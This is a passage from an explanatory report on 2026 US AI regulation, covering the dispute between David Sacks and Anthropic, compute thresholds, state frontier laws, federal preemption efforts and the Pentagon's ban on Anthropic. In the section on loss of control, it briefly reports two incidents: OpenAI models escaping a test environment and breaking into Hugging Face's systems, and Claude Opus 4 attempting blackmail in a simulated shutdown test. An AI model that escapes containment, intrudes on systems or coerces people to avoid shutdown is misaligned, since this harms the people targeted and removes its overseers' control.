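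Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost every company $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue, which according to Kahn was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10 per cent, and one with $40 million could not pay. Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but he points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

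Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies, so the dispute is mostly about where they set the thresholds. On 30 November 2026 Sacks objected that 10^25 FLOP is only about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that leading models require, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He has a point, because a well-funded start-up could afford that much computation. At $2 an hour per chip, the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach 10^25 FLOP for about $5.6 million, or perhaps two or three times that, since real chips run below their peak speed.

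The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework would nonetheless exempt that start-up. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He had oversimplified SB 53, though, because any developer that trains a model above California's threshold must report critical incidents, whatever its revenue. The law's $500 million revenue test applies only to heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

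Anthropic's October draft bill made the threshold more contentious. It classes models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He was objecting to the bill's scope rather than to every safety rule. His objection would be right for a law that relied on computation alone, but a revenue or spending test would remove most of the problem.

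Even then, the rules could eventually affect start-ups. A growing start-up approaching $500 million in revenue would face a sudden increase in its duties. The capability test that Anthropic has suggested for a future law could also cover smaller companies.

### How the rules would reach a small company

A start-up with $40 million in revenue might sell software for checking insurance claims that is built on Claude, and pay Anthropic $10 million a year for access. It would have no direct duties under Anthropic's June framework because it falls far below the revenue and spending thresholds. OpenAI's blueprint sets no threshold, so it is not yet clear whether it would cover the start-up.

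The start-up would stay well below a computation threshold even if it further trained an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a billion tokens of insurance documents, that is about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or one 24,000th of 10^25. Congress would have to make clear that the original developer's computation does not count toward the start-up's total.

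The rules would affect the start-up indirectly through its supplier, Anthropic. If Anthropic spread a $50 million compliance cost evenly across its revenue, the start-up's bill would rise by less than $8,000 a year. Losing access to the model would do far more damage. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, reports that customers had no access to Anthropic's newest models from 12 June 2026, when export controls took effect, until 1 July. A statutory power to suspend models could have the same effect, although a court procedure might give customers more warning. The start-up could protect itself by keeping a second supplier.

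An open-weight model would offer better protection, since nobody can take back a copy that the start-up already has. But for the same reason, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or recall it when someone finds a flaw. If the law held large developers responsible for keeping safeguards effective after release, some might stop publishing their best models. The start-up could keep its old copy but might never get an improved version.

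In August 2026, five months after leaving office, Sacks called voluntary testing a "Trojan horse" that could become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had openly proposed making testing mandatory. Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, quotes him as saying that once the assessment had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the US market. If a foreign developer refused to take part, an American start-up running its open-weight model might break the law, whatever the start-up's revenue.

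Amodei told his critics in August that he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. That does not resolve how a developer could prevent misuse of a model it no longer controls. The capture argument is strongest for open-weight models, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from any rule that made open ones scarcer. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, makes this argument from outside government.

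### Are the risks exaggerated?

On a podcast in May 2025, while in office, Sacks called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought companies had exaggerated them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", as Freedom Bunker quotes him. That August he again argued against the "doomer" view, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

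Kahn recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. After that, it is hard to say there is no evidence for loss of control. But the incident was far from a catastrophe. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that it would not have met the draft bill's thresholds for damage or deaths. The warnings about mass death still rest on a judgement that more capable models could fail in similar ways with far worse results.

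Some critics cite the evidence of danger themselves. Wilcox accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy, citing an extreme simulated shutdown test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs. If this result matters, it supports Anthropic's warning as well as the complaint that the company keeps building such models. The administration has also acted on some of these concerns. Platformer reports that the administration revived government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that its own officials had mocked.

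### Do the advocates want an advantage?

Stigler's theory does not require bad faith, because people at a company can believe their warnings and still prefer the rules that suit their business. In his October 2025 statement, Amodei said that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. Giving up revenue is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay, though it may also earn the company goodwill in Washington.

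Safety advocates also accused Anthropic of self-interest over the October draft bill. thezvi concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports criticism that evaluators could certify themselves without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering developers the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* also claims that Anthropic has weakened bills before.

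Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting strict rules that burden its competitors, while the safety advocates accuse it of wanting weak rules that protect itself. The draft fits the second accusation better, because its cheap audits and high bar for blocking a model would do little to stop a competitor. Both accusations are compatible with Stigler's theory, in which an industry may seek weak regulation as readily as strict.

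Research on AI lobbying also gives reason to worry about weak rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are expert opinions rather than measurements of influence, and they do not show what Anthropic intends.

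Sacks also has a financial interest. His venture capital firm can profit from start-ups that face few rules, just as Anthropic can profit from rules that favour closed models. Neither interest is evidence of whether a proposed rule would work. On 30 November, Sacks asked whether Amodei was unaware of what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. The question was fair on preemption, where Amodei's essay differed from Anthropic's draft, but it was not an argument against testing models for dangerous capabilities.

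### Would testing create a queue?

Sacks made his "DMV for AI" argument in August 2026, when he was no longer an official. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He was mainly criticising Hassabis's plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune (2026).

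Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks calling the self-regulation in this plan "a total fig leaf" for a new government regulator. Sacks also attacked Amodei's preferred model, the Federal Aviation Administration, because it can take years to approve a new product. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants an agency that could block model releases from the start. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews that might later become mandatory.

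Whether a queue forms depends on the number of models that need review and the number of reviewers. Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year, and a team needs four weeks for each review. Three teams could handle all 30 models. If a lower threshold raised the number of developers to 100, each releasing models at the same rate, the agency would need 47 teams. A narrow law could therefore avoid the long queues that Sacks predicts if Congress paid for enough reviewers.

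Even a four-week review sets a company back, because its best model may be ahead of competitors' models for only a few months. OpenAI would limit the delay by letting companies release a model once a deadline had passed, though an understaffed agency might then miss a dangerous one. Anthropic's June framework would not require government approval before release. Amodei's November principles make outside testing compulsory, so the objection that models would wait in a queue applies more strongly to them.

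### Would delay help China?

Trump himself has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This argument therefore has clearer official backing than the queue objection. Sacks says that China "will not adopt the same constraints". If American companies were six months ahead and a rule delayed each new generation by two months, China would catch up after three generations, assuming its companies kept their present pace.

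That assumption is uncertain, because Chinese companies partly depend on American technology. Amodei hopes to slow them with his proposed controls on chips and data centres, and with tougher action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. But these measures might not work. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

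The administration has not put protecting the lead above every other goal. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped. In a 2025 interview summarised in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), Sacks argued that strategic chip exports were a way to maintain American leadership. Amodei argues that Chinese data centres full of American chips threaten that leadership more than a state law covering only the largest companies does.

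Kahn also replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. This does not answer Sacks very well, because such rules would not slow the training of a frontier model. Kahn makes a more useful comparison with the Cold War, which the United States won while regulating the manufacture and transport of nuclear material fairly strictly.

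### Are existing law and market pressure enough?

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They do not need permission, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors, and its restraint cannot protect the public from their models.

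Companies could agree to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce might violate antitrust law. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes a demand that companies stop asking to have that law suspended "so you can form a cartel". A statute could avoid the antitrust problem because every company would be following a public rule rather than a private agreement, but it would still need to treat smaller competitors fairly.

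Existing law also offers some protection. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop further testing of its advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place, thezvi reports. The threat of damages gives companies a reason to take care, but courts usually award damages after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Market pressure is limited too, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may not be customers of the company whose model the attacker used.

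### Would an agency have too much power?

According to Kahn, Sacks wrote in August that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". The investor Gavin Baker had just claimed that Anthropic envisaged a future in which only the company and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. Baker based this on a remark that people he trusted attributed to Amodei. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense".

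The concern about government power does not depend on that story. Bullock, who wants stronger safety rules, accepts that a president who disliked an AI company could abuse an emergency power to shut down models. Anthropic's draft bill addresses this by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argues that the draft protects developers too much. The department would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer.

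Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended a meaningful standard of proof but agreed it could not be so high that the government never used the power. He pointed to the emergency procedures for workplace and chemical dangers. thezvi objects that an AI catastrophe might be irreversible, so he wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

The administration already has considerable power over AI companies without a new agency. In June it restricted two Anthropic models under export control law, and Cimino says the draft bill would leave those controls in place. A safety statute would therefore add to the government's powers, and would restrain officials only if Congress also limited their use of the existing ones.

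### Divisions among Republicans

Republicans split along different lines on different questions. On chip exports, Amodei has claimed Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley as allies, since both oppose filling Chinese data centres with American chips. We can infer little from this about Cotton's view of domestic safety tests. Hawley has supported such tests too, and in September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a federal testing programme.

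The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee helped lead the effort to remove it after withdrawing from a compromise that would have kept a shorter version. She took the same side as Anthropic but for different reasons, mainly to protect children and creative workers.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also campaigned against the moratorium. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban goes further than anything Amodei has proposed. Bannon holds no government office, but his opposition makes it harder for Sacks to present resistance to AI rules as the natural position of Trump's supporters.

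Security concerns of the kind that Bessent and Cairncross handle have pushed administration policy away from Sacks's position. But the review of new models under the June order is voluntary, which is less than Anthropic wants. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that both sides of the regulation debate opposed the order's testing framework.

Some Republicans in Congress now accept the case for legislation on catastrophic risk. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, and Celeste Maloy of Utah has released an outline of an AI bill with two Democrats. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium in 2025, has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to The News International.

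Preemption still limits this agreement. Cimino says some members of Congress are reluctant to pass safety rules that do not also limit state or federal regulation. By the end of November, Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

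## How has the administration tried to stop state AI laws?

The administration has tried to stop state AI laws through Congress, the courts, federal grants and regulatory agencies. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law to override them, and the lawsuits that the Justice Department had joined or backed had produced no ruling against a state. The administration came closest to succeeding in Colorado, where legislators replaced a broad AI law weeks after the department went to court. But that law dealt with discrimination. The three state laws on catastrophic risk, which resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI want from Congress, remain in place.

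### What the frontier laws require

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. None of them requires developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, which the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the strictest state proposals failed and milder ones, close to what companies already did, became law.

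Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. Both states' laws require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois kept its requirement for outside evaluation. SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026).

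| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days, sooner for the most severe | Within 72 hours | Required |
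| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer could comply with all three by following the strictest rule on each point. It would still need lawyers to work through differences in scope and thresholds, but that is a small expense for a frontier company. This kind of law also has support beyond the administration's opponents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

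### The moratorium of 2025

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the Republican budget bill. The moratorium would probably have prevented California from enforcing SB 53.

AI companies disagreed about preemption. Amodei opposed the moratorium in The New York Times in June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to exempt developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Much of the wider industry also wanted preemption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the Senate vote as a defeat for technology companies.

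State officials did not divide neatly by party over the moratorium. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it even though he had signed his state's AI law. Forty attorneys general opposed it, including Colorado's own, Phil Weiser, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC is a civil liberties group that has contested every later federal attempt to preempt state AI laws.

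### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump turned to his own powers. In the order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that 50 different sets of rules burdened start-ups, that some states forced ideological bias into models, and that some regulated beyond their borders. He gave these instructions:

- The Attorney General would create a task force within 30 days whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
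- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that might compel disclosures in breach of the Constitution.
- States on the list would lose access to some of the money in the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for high-speed internet connections.
- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants from states with such laws, unless a state agreed not to enforce them while it received the money.
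- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws.
- Two White House advisers would draft a law for Congress.

Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. But the instructions about disclosure fit the frontier laws well, because those laws mostly require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI, but he made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

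The order gave Sacks a role in almost every step. He was to be consulted on the lawsuits, the Commerce list, the grants and both agency proceedings, and to co-write the draft law. Two months earlier he had blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", so one of the company's harshest critics was now helping to choose which state laws the government would target. This hints at a link between the order and the dispute with Anthropic, but the order's main example did not concern frontier safety, and the administration had wanted to discourage state regulation since at least July 2025.

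Attorney General Pam Bondi created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on 9 January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes a memo in which she planned to argue that state laws were unlawful, interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal regulations. A separate Justice Department task force, created in November 2026, coordinates enforcement in cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

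The Commerce Department was slower. It missed its 11 March deadline for the list and had still not published it when the law firm Jenner & Block summarised the position that spring in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The delay mattered because the broadband penalty applies only to states on the list, and the FCC's deadline runs from the day the list is published. The penalty covers only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allows.

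### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

An executive order instructs federal officials but does not override state laws. Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them can do that.

Congress has often preempted state laws. When it deregulated airlines, it barred states from controlling the airlines' prices, routes and services. In the Clean Air Act, it restricted state rules on emissions from new vehicles unless the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts these statutes with the task force, which has no comparable law to enforce. Its lawyers must instead persuade a judge that a state has violated the Constitution or an existing federal law.

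Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wrote four days after the order that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Weiser went further in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*, saying that without Congress the president has no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for them. He had good grounds for the claim about punishment, since Congress controls federal spending. But the Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law it considers unconstitutional, and in Colorado it used a power Congress had granted it in 1964.

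Trump accepted part of this argument in the order, writing that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. Six days after the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending federal money on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

### The framework of March 2026 and the case for one rulebook

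The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. CSIS describes a lean document with seven parts, one of which calls for preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws, including those not yet passed. The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership but warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge".

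CCIA's best-known argument for preemption is an estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of the estimated savings is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. The total would fall to about $320 billion if preemption produced only half that revenue, and to about $39 billion if it had no effect on adoption.

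The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so even if it is correct, it is weak evidence about the effects of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and most of them had nothing to do with frontier models. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI scheduling tool has little reason to care whether the developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours or 15 days.

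Schruers made a better case for federal preemption at a conference on 1 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they would need to do so. Following the strictest rule does not help a company when two rules conflict. He also expected inconsistent rules to hurt small businesses most, and said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim.

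Butler agreed that a national standard could be useful. He wanted Congress to match the strongest protections in state law and leave courts to resolve any remaining direct conflicts. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how strict the standard should be and whether states could go beyond it.

### The lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, was the country's first comprehensive state AI law. It would have required developers of AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using these systems would have had to assess the systems' impact every year.

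Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its Grok model says to suit Colorado's idea of fairness. It also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the law would apply to any system that affected a single Colorado resident. The Supreme Court weakened that kind of argument in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California pork law whose costs fell mostly on farmers in other states.

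The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche certified that the case was "of general public importance". Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, that gave the government a right to intervene in an equal protection case, and the judge let it join the same day, the local outlet Rocky Mountain Voice reports.

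The department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A lender's model might ignore race but still approve 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent from another. The department reasoned that a law against such unintended gaps pushes the developer to treat people differently by race to close them. It also objected that the law exempted efforts to increase diversity. In the Justice Department's announcement (2026), Harmeet Dhillon, who leads its Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

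This argument would be of little use against the frontier laws, which do not regulate how a model treats different groups. xAI's claims about compelled speech and interstate commerce could pose a greater threat to those laws if a court accepted them, since SB 53 also requires companies to publish information and applies to developers based outside California.

No court has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado. xAI agreed not to seek an injunction until Colorado had written detailed rules, and the state agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on that request (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, 2026).

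Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessments and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general. From January 2027, a company that uses an automated system in an important decision must tell the person affected. If the decision goes against that person, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where commercially reasonable, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). EPIC complained that Colorado had removed important safety and testing requirements.

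Federal pressure probably hastened the change, but Colorado's leaders already wanted it. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Enforcement was paused because a working group's proposal was expected to replace the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The replacement then passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1 (LawFuel, 2026), so it had support well beyond the administration's allies.

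The case is still open. Colorado adopted its final rules in the second half of November 2026, and xAI then had 28 days to ask for an injunction against the new law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If xAI asks for one, Colorado cannot enforce the law until the court decides.

### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline in Trump's order. The FTC (2026) reasons that consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company that secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological ends may be deceiving them, which federal law prohibits. If a state law requires the distortion, the FTC argues, a company cannot obey both laws, and federal law overrides the state law.

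EPIC (2026) replied that a company does not deceive its customers by complying with a consumer protection law, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. The deception theory also concerns only undisclosed objectives, so a company could avoid deceiving anyone by telling users that it had adjusted its model to comply with Colorado law. That disclosure would largely remove the conflict between state and federal law.

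The FTC's main example was a Colorado law whose repeal Polis had signed seven weeks earlier, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC's policy statement was still a proposal at the end of November. Even a final version would be guidance rather than a binding regulation, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), and a court could reject its reasoning.

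The statement matters less to frontier developers than the FCC proceeding that Trump also ordered. SB 53 does not tell companies what their models should say, so complying with it seems unlikely to deceive users. A federal disclosure standard from the FCC would overlap directly with SB 53, but the agency would first have to show that Congress had given it power over AI models.

### Rulings in California and Minnesota

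xAI has also challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose the data they use to train models. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it, saying xAI had not shown that the law would expose trade secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). Of xAI's three cases, this one bears most closely on the frontier laws, because it tests whether a state can make an AI developer publish information about its models.

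In July xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban during the lawsuit. He found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and that it had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to seek relief, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). Because the decision rested largely on delay and harm, another court could still accept xAI's free speech argument.

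In both Colorado and Minnesota, the administration used its legal power to help a frontier developer resist state rules. Developers that want such rules are worse off when a state law is overturned, but neither case targeted them.

The administration has had more success against the Utah frontier bill that the White House opposed in February 2026. The bill would have made AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Keith reports that its sponsor, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, withdrew it but said at the December conference that he would reintroduce it in the coming session.

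## Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its views?

A federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled that a parallel action by the Pentagon was not such a punishment. The immediate dispute was over the terms on which the military could use Claude, not over legislation. Neither court found that Anthropic had been punished for supporting AI safety laws, and the appeals court expressly rejected the idea.

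### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and for more than a year the relationship went well. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

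From March 2025 military users had a version of Claude called Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial product. Its usage policy let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon by itself. These terms were binding only by contract, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

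In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft clauses from December. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also believed that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an analyst may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could compile files on millions of people.

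The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on its use of AI. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Officials also had a practical concern. Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to that, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

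Both sides also argued in public. Amodei wrote about surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay in January and discussed them with The New York Times in February. Hegseth said his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

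### The ban of 27 February

In a Truth Social post 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to strong-arm the military. He threatened to use the full power of the presidency against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it did not help with the transition.

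A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Civilian agencies complied quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Claude that day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it on 28 February, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 2 March that his department would stop using it.

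Hegseth signed the formal decision only on 3 March, after the announcements, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

### The two designations

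Hegseth had used two statutes, both of which let an agency exclude a supplier that might compromise its information technology. The typical danger is a manufacturer that builds a backdoor into its equipment for a foreign spy service. In its 2012 instructions for the older statute's predecessor, the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the use of the older statute against Anthropic unprecedented.

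| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Congressional concern in 2010 about global technology suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction or other manipulation of a product |
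| Reviewing court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
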